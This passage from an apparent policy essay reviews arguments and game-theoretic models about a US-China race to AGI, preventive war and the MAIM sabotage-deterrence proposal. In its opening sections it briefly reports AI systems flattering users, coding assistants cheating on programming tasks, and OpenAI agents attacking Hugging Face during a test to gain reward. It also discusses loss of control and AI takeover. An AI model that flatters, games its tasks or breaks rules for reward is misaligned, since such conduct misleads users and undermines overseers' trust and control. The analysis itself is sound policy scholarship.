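Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its preparations for AGI, takes the opposite view of speed in the same volume. He thinks competition makes companies careless, and most of his evidence comes from their conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written safety policy in 2025 that allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. In 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 their published reports described outside testing that lasted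 between a few days and a few weeks.

Brundage thinks practice is not enough to explain this change, though it might explain some of it, since a company that has tested ten models should need less time for the eleventh. If the companies had only become more efficient, they would also have fixed more of the known problems before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and users reported that coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated on programming tasks.

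Security has also lagged. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. According to Brundage, RAND's experts thought the leading companies were years away from reliable protection against the best state hackers, while the companies expected to have extremely capable systems within months or years.

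This is good evidence that competing companies take risks with safety. It is weaker evidence about a race between states, because Anthropic and OpenAI would compete for customers even if the United States and China agreed to slow down. A government could make a national project safer by giving it more money and better security, and by removing the pressure to release products. But it could also exempt the project from safety rules and keep failed tests secret. Whether the project would be safer depends on whether the government fears an accident more than losing the race.

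Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare several states doing this at once to a global game of Russian roulette.

### Do the reasons for racing also make it dangerous?

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the greater the military advantage superintelligence offers, the more dangerous it is to race for it. They grant their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They conclude that rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. They add that a system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. And since a lasting lead would require very rapid progress, developers would have little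 time to find out whether their safety methods still worked.

The argument is strong against a government that expects total dominance, but weaker against one that expects a smaller advantage, such as five years of better submarines and cyber defences. Rivals would have less reason to attack such a project, and losing control of it might be survivable. But a smaller advantage also justifies fewer risks, so this reply is a better defence of ordinary military competition than of a rush to AGI.

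Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that starts a race faces three dangers. It may lose the race, cause a war or lose control of what it builds. They think international relations scholars have neglected the third danger most, and that it could end in human extinction. They cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, as evidence that today's systems already break rules to get a reward. The incident shows that control can fail with existing AI, but not how often it would fail with a superintelligence.

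Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving alignment would not make a race safe. An AI that obeys its owners could help them seize power, or its development could provoke a war. Rapid change could wear down institutions until they collapsed, and people could hand over decisions bit by bit until they no longer controlled anything important. Several small risks like these can add up to a large one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of these four dangers, and an AI takeover, has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the dangers are independent, though they probably are not. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is then about 14 per cent, and it rises to about 27 per cent if racing doubles each risk to 6 per cent.

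Nuclear war is the danger they describe in most detail. Besides the threat to hidden missiles and submarines, they warn that cheap autonomous weapons could do serious damage without clearly justifying nuclear retaliation. The victim might then strike back with conventional forces and start an escalation neither side wanted. Much of this could happen without an AGI race, since armed forces want drones and better sensors anyway. Racing adds to the danger mainly by increasing suspicion and leaving less time to negotiate limits.

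The argument that AGI's advantage is exaggerated is compatible with the argument that it could lead to war, because a rival's mistaken belief in the advantage could be enough to start one. The worst case for a racing state is therefore that everyone believes the advantage is large and it turns out to be small.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Katzke and Futerman admit that racing can still be rational. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the American government considers these outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than 20 per cent.

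The example leaves out several of the dangers above. The two choices would be about equally bad if going ahead also carried an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, or an 11 per cent chance that China would still finish first. Theft alone matters less. If China had an even chance of stealing the system, and then a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the copy, the American risk would rise from 10 to 14.5 per cent. But a war risk of only about 6 per cent would then make holding back the better choice.

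China's response matters even more. If American restraint made China less eager and cut its chance of success from 20 per cent to below 10, the United States should hold back even with no risk of war or theft. If China were determined and had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding whatever the Americans did, racing would be the better choice unless the risk of war passed about 55 per cent. Someone who accepts every warning about loss of control can therefore still favour racing if they are sure enough that China won't stop.

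The example also treats Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction. Suppose China, too, would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. American restraint would then mean a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, while going ahead would mean a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Ignoring war and theft, the United States should hold back if it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this position when discussing the risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

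None of these probabilities is known, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. On current evidence, the case for an all-out race looks weak, because it depends on a large and lasting advantage, a good chance of keeping control and a rival that would race anyway, and nobody has shown that all three are likely. The evidence better supports protecting model weights, watching for a secret Chinese programme and sharing safety methods that do not improve weapons. Clear evidence of such a programme would make the case for racing much stronger, but the risks of war and loss of control would remain.

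## Why might states race even if all would prefer not to?

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival is making the same guess about it. Both may end up racing even if they would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if each gains by racing whatever the other does, and an assurance game if each would hold back provided it trusted the other to do the same. Building trust can end a race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

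### Two payoff tables

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out a model that can produce either game. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a normal pace and a faster one that puts less effort into safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

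Abraham and colleagues use only letters, so the numbers here are invented. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25. If both countries hold back, each gets 6 on average. If one races alone, it gets 8 minus *c* and its rival gets 4 minus *c*. If both race, each gets 6 minus *c*. The tables list the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

**Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1)**

| | China holds back | China races |
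|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). The same is true for China, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. A promise not to race does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

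**Assurance game (*c* = 3)**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the United States prefers to hold back if China does (6 against 5), but still prefers to race if China races (3 against 1). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, since neither government gains by changing course alone. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

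### Which beliefs change the game

Racing while the other side holds back raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in both tables. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. Two governments in the first table, where *c* is 1, would therefore be in an assurance game if they came to believe that racing is more than twice as dangerous as they had thought. The same would happen if they decided that coming second is not so bad, so that *A* − *B* fell from 8 to below 4, or that speed makes little difference to who wins, so that *x* rose above 0.375.

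In an assurance game, a government will hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*. If the gain is 2 and *c* is only slightly higher, the government has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. If *c* is 10, any probability above 20 per cent is enough. A shared fear of disaster can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust.

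But this fear prevents a race only if both governments share it. Suppose Beijing believes that *c* is 3 and Washington believes that it is 1. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race too if it understands this. Defence Secretary Hegseth has published his view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, which implies a low value of *c*, at least for today's military AI. Chinese planners can read that view. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments share the same view of the dangers and rewards, and list this assumption among the model's limits.

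They also assume that one racing country creates the whole danger, which is why a country never gains by holding back against a rival that races. If a second racer added to the danger, this could change. In the assurance game, for example, if *c* were 3 with one racer but more than 5 with two, each country should hold back whatever the other did. It is unclear whether a second project adds much to the danger, but a government that thinks it does has a reason to hold back even if it doesn't trust its rival.

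### When countries choose again and again

Governments can revise their choice every year, so if one country cheats, others may respond. In theory, the threat of a response should not sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do not always behave this way. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their version of the game 100 times for pennies, both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds.

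Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a race to build it has no known last round. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving each round some chance of producing AGI, which ends the game. They assume that both countries hold back until one races, after which both race in every later round. With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma, and ignoring any profits made before AGI arrives, a country that races first gains 2 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. But it loses 1 for certain, because both countries will then race until one of them succeeds. Racing first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in that round is above 50 per cent.

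Expecting AGI soon can make restraint harder, because a rival may not have time to notice cheating and respond before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year and the rival needs the whole year to notice and respond, a state does better by cheating. If the rival needs only three months, the chance of AGI arriving in that time is about 20 per cent, and restraint is the better choice. Restraint therefore depends a lot on how quickly governments could check compliance.

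This result can fail if countries profit from AI before AGI arrives. If cheating earned a country an extra 1 in sales even in a round that ended without AGI, the country would gain by cheating however distant AGI was. But Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if two careful countries earn more before AGI than two racing ones, as they might if customers avoided unreliable AI.

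Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In his models, repetition, "wonder weapons," and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. In both papers, shared danger is therefore the main reason for restraint.

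### How much safety a lead can buy

Governments and companies choose how much safety to give up as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much it minds the other side winning.

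Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

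*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. It has no reason to choose a lower level, since that would only make a disaster more likely.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.4 without being overtaken. The other team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up, and it would gain nothing by doing so. It values a rival's success at half its own, so a 40 per cent chance of the rival's success is worth as much to it as a 20 per cent chance of its own. If enmity is 1, the same lead allows safety of only 0.2, because a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster will give up all its safety if that lets it win. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although neither team's capability has changed.

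In this model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead does. That is a problem for the plan of Aschenbrenner and others to win a "healthy lead" and use it to work on safety. If the effort to get ahead convinces China that an American victory would be a catastrophe, the longer lead may add no safety.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also vary how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both take full precautions, because cutting safety improves their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, their formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 per cent.

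A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and can be careful, so the danger comes mainly from cases in which both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that are close in capability also cut back on safety. But public knowledge can also reduce the danger. If the enmity and the range of capabilities are both half as large, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public knowledge.

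The team with the highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They give the team that is ahead a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the team ahead wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety goes back to *D*/*e*.

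Luck usually makes the race safer, because giving up safety improves a team's chances by less. Luck also changes the effect of openness. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness reduces risk more when it reveals that one side is far behind than it increases risk when it reveals that the two are close.

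Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see how close the contest was and rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret, and no rival sped up in response. They give only one case for each combination of gap (small or large) and knowledge (private or public), which is enough to explain the model but not to test it.

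They suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the route to success becomes clearer. American, German and Soviet physicists published important work on nuclear fission until about 1940, while a bomb still looked uncertain. American physicists then began to conceal their results. If AI companies are right that more computing power reliably produces better models, the race to AGI may have become more decisive in the same way. That would weaken Sarah Kreps's case for openness, at least about who is ahead. But in an assurance game, evidence that a rival is holding back makes restraint more attractive, so governments might do well to share proof of their precautions before they share test scores.

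A longer lead does not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a country that is behind avoids risky technology until it catches up, as long as it is not very capable or enmity is moderate. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a longer lead that both sides know about makes the leader more careful. But they also report a 2021 finding by Stafford and others that a larger gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high and safer when it is low. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, but when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap.

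### What happens when people play

These models assume that governments calculate correctly. Games with human players can show what officials and experts do when they have to argue about the dangers and rewards for themselves.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one of RAND's "Day After" exercises. Participants advised the US president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for direct government support.

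Participants' advice depended largely on beliefs that also appear in the payoff tables. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Their estimates of the advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could destabilize a crisis with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true, and whether the advantage would last.

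This is useful evidence about how such beliefs shape advice, but it only weakly indicates whether a race would start. The scenario told participants that China was already racing, and nobody played a Chinese government that could have responded to American restraint. Six discussions without a comparison group also can't show how often officials would choose to race. Some other exercises in the series provide little evidence about racing. In one, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants mainly wanted better analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance.

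RAND's Breakwater game deals more directly with how the rivalry could become unstable. The subtitle of RAND's 2026 report on the game, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, includes the phrase "Initial Observations", so the report is better read as a source of ideas to test than as a measurement of the risk.

A group of academics has been developing another game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019. Players use cards and dice at a table to act out the development of AI. By late 2024 the organisers had run 43 games over four years. Players reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises often changed the course of the game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the simulations support the fear that competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. But the organisers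 drew these patterns from their own experience of running the games. They also wrote the rules, and a designer who expects haste to cause accidents will probably make haste dangerous in the game.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with a similar weakness. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is evidence of how people behave under pressure to win, but the higher chance of war was the moderator's judgement.

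Randomised games would provide better evidence. The think tank CSIS ran crisis games of this kind in early 2023, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied what they knew about a rival's military AI. Nobody seems to have done the same for the decision to race. An experiment could give some teams evidence that AGI offers a lasting advantage and others evidence that it doesn't, with real players on both sides. (Researchers have also had language models play wargames, but those show how the models behave, not how governments do.)

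### What two-player models leave out

Abraham and colleagues' most obvious omission is companies. They assume that governments set the pace, but in the Two Moonshots scenario the American company moved first and the government had to respond. A company may also count only part of the damage a disaster would do to everyone else. Suppose the full damage is 3, so that two governments would be in an assurance game. Companies competing for the same prizes but bearing only a third of the damage would face the payoffs in the first table, and would race even if they trusted each other. Governments could change that by making companies pay for more of the damage.

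A leader's payoffs can differ from the country's. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that talk of an "AI race" makes it politically difficult to cooperate without seeming to give up an advantage. If domestic politics lowered a president's payoff for holding back by 1.5, the 6 for mutual restraint in the assurance game would fall to 4.5, less than the 5 for racing alone. The president would then face a prisoner's dilemma, even though the country's payoffs were still those of an assurance game.

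Allies can change a race by controlling key supplies or by joining it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has some control over how fast China can advance. An ally that doubts American protection might start its own project. France did this with nuclear weapons and tested its first in 1960, although it was a member of NATO.

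Every additional competitor makes restraint harder. In the assurance game, the United States can hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that nobody else will race. If China is the only rival and the United States is 80 per cent sure that China will hold back, that condition is met. If there is also a third country, of which it is equally sure, and the two rivals decide independently, the chance that both hold back is 64 per cent, which is below the threshold. More teams also usually raise the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 53 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. Merging projects would lower it again.

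The tables also leave out the option of attacking a rival before it finishes, which political scientists study with bargaining models of preventive war. And they assume that AGI arrives at a definite moment that everyone can see. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AGI may not emerge at one moment or in a way that others can observe. A country could then keep racing after it had won, or abandon restraint because it wrongly believed that its rival had finished. But if AGI arrived gradually, coming second might be less harmful, which would give both countries less reason to race.

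## Could fear of falling behind lead to an attack, and what would prevent it?

A government that is losing a race to AGI can race harder, accept second place, or attack the leader's laboratories, data centres or power supply while it is still strong enough. War is so destructive that both sides would normally do better to make a deal. For example, the leader could offer its rival a share of the economic benefits or promise never to use AGI as a weapon. But the rival may have no reason to believe such a promise.

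### Why a stronger rival's promises are hard to believe

James Fearon gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting destroys lives and wealth, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to a war. One reason Fearon gave for why states sometimes fail to reach it is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can make a generous offer today, but it cannot credibly promise to be as generous later, because it will then be able to demand more and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The weakening state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

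This can happen even if neither government is aggressive, mistaken or dishonest. The rising state's president may intend to keep the promise, but the other state also has to worry about the next president. AGI could make the problem unusually severe, because the promise would have to hold even after the rising state had gained enough power that it might be able to ignore everyone else.

### When an attack pays

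A simple model with invented numbers shows how likely such a change has to look before an attack makes sense. Two states want a region worth 1. Payoffs are averages over time, with a weight of 0.1 on the first period and 0.9 on all later periods. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only 10 per cent if its rival gains a decisive lead. The winner keeps the region for good, and a war lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.15.

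Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to the declining state. Fighting after the shift would be worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the state would give up the region instead and get 0.

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is the whole region for the first period. After that, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.35 if the shift has not happened and 0 if it has. If the shift has a probability of *q*, peace is worth at most

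0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 0.35 = 0.415 − 0.315*q*.

This falls below 0.35 when *q* is above about 0.21. So the declining state does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a decisive shift is more than about 21 per cent, even if the shift is unlikely.

If the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the loss from war rises to 0.45. Fighting now is then worth only 0.05, while peace is worth at least 0.1 because the rival can hand over the region for the first period. Attacking is therefore worse than peace even if the shift is certain. The table shows how this and other changes, made one at a time, affect the threshold.

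| Change to the example | Attack pays if the chance of a decisive shift is above |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| War costs 0.25 | 33% |
| The shift takes about twice as long, so the first period counts for 0.2 | 46% |
| The declining state would still have a 40% chance of winning after the shift | 72% |
| War costs 0.45 | Never pays |

Gradual change is also much safer than sudden change. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is certain to fall from 50 to 10 per cent, but in eight steps of five points, one per period. Before the first step, war is worth 0.35 and peace can be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Peace can also be worth more than war at every later step, so the state never has a reason to attack, although it ends up just as weak as after a sudden fall. The rival can keep the peace in the first period by handing over at least 80 per cent of the region.

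The model's result for nuclear retaliation depends on what is at stake. A nuclear war would be far worse than losing a disputed region, but a leader who thinks that losing the race means losing the country will see the war as less bad by comparison and might still attack. In the model, victory is also final, whereas a strike on a laboratory may delay the rival by only a year or two.

### Past attacks and past restraint

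Leaders have often acted on fears of decline. In 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, expected Russia's army to become too strong to beat within two or three years, and wanted to fight before then. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders expected their fuel to run out while the American navy grew. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor, though they knew the American economy was far larger than theirs.

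In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate. American chip controls put much less pressure on China than the oil embargo put on Japan, since China makes some chips itself and its ships can sail without the most advanced ones. The two cases would be more alike if Beijing came to believe that its survival depended on those advanced chips.

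Attacks on nuclear programmes are more like a strike on an AI project, because the target is a future capability. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, which international inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria and did not publicly acknowledge it for more than ten years. Syria denied building a reactor and did not retaliate. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar.

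States have also considered such attacks and held back. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping it together, but the Soviets showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

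Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. This fits the model, but nuclear deterrence does not explain every case, because the United States also chose not to strike China's programme in 1964, when China could not yet have retaliated with a bomb. A strike may also fail to end the threat. The destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed one route to a bomb but gave Iraq a reason to look for another that was easier to hide. An AI project might likewise respond to a strike by moving to smaller or secret data centres.

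### Fear of a weapon that may be impossible

The threshold in the model depends on what the declining state believes. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a leader who thinks a decisive shift is 30 per cent likely may see a reason to attack. Mueller stresses this danger of misperception. Mistaken beliefs can lead to war. The main public justification for the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a stock of chemical and biological weapons and a nuclear programme that Iraq no longer had.

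Mueller lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring: attacks nobody can resist, near-perfect defences, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate another country's politics. A government that expects its rival to turn wealth into weapons could see economic growth alone as a decisive shift in power.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes a paper that sorts the possible responses to a lead in AGI. It covers both the case where a rival appears about to win the race and the case where a state has already built AGI and others are challenging its new position. The paper concentrates on preventive action, such as undermining an opponent's AI development, and uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what might lead a government to choose it. It finds that not knowing what AGI can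 do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but that leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

A state that built AGI first might also attack, trying to destroy rival projects before they caught up, so winning the race would not necessarily end the danger of war. The losing state might not resort to violence at all. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, expecting to make better use of the technology. In that case, China would want to steal American research rather than destroy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

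*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of factors that affect the risk of preventive war. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from a version of the paper that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long argued that people should believe in it. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may also make them more willing to attack.

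Mueller is fairly hopeful that the race won't cause a large war. It would do so only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Wars between states are rare, and leaders usually avoid risks they can see. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate. A simple calculation supports this worry. Suppose falling behind would do a state 30 units of harm, war would do it 100, and sabotage would cut the chance of falling behind from 50 to 25 per cent. Sabotage then reduces the expected harm from falling behind by 7.5 units, so it is worthwhile unless it has more than a 7.5 per cent chance of starting a war.

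### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning this temptation into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. A government that expected this would not try. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

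The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to find out how far a rival had got. Next it might secretly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If the rival kept going, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. The state would hope that a milder step would persuade the rival to stop before anyone used missiles.

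For MAIM to stay stable, each side needs to understand the other's escalation ladder and see into its data centres. The proposal also calls for building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call for talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and they warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement for some years, until states can set up a more stable system with better verification.

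The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM a state strikes before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also shows a weakness, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia do.

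MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the forecast as the claim that great powers will use force to stop a rival's superintelligence project because they fear for their survival. The forecast could be right even if the policy is a bad idea. Hendrycks and Khoja use this distinction to reply to critics who blame MAIM for the danger of war, arguing that a race to superintelligence would create the danger anyway.

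### Where would the line be?

A state can deter an action only if its rival knows which action it means. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that MAD has a clear red line, because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, finds in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

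Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do have a red line, which is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development with no people involved. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were designing the next generation by themselves. They also say a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has yet used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

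The power grid is a helpful example only up to a point. Millions of people would notice a blackout within seconds, but fully automated research would happen inside a company's buildings, and the company could keep a few people in the process for appearances. Ambiguity about how a state will respond can work when the forbidden act is easy to see, but it is much riskier when the act is hard to see.

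Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are of months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they needed more warning. But earlier red lines would forbid more activity that might be harmless, which would make them harder to agree on.

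### Acting on a false alarm

Mazarr and Mueller, together with their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman, have warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival has begun a recursion. Spies detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when there isn't one. If they raise the alarm, the chance that it is real is only

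0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32 per cent.

Only about 32 per cent of alarms would be correct. But if a real recursion would bring a decisive shift, that is still well above the 21 per cent threshold for war in the model without nuclear retaliation, so a government could rationally go to war over a report that was probably wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the problem isn't unique to MAIM. They argue that states racing to superintelligence will be tempted to act early under any doctrine if they can't see each other's progress, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to let inspectors in and start with mild measures. This reply is fair but incomplete, and better monitoring of data centres would help. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 83 per cent.

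But a public doctrine of sabotage can also make intelligence about rival AI projects worse, because a company that expects foreign agents to damage its training runs has good reason to hide those runs. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that sudden jumps in capability could catch even a well-informed government off guard. States may therefore need inspections before they can safely adopt the doctrine, even though the doctrine is supposed to lead to those inspections.

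### Can sabotage stop a large AI project?

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are much easier to attack, because the most advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories also have weak security. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and a powerful state could block them for months or years.

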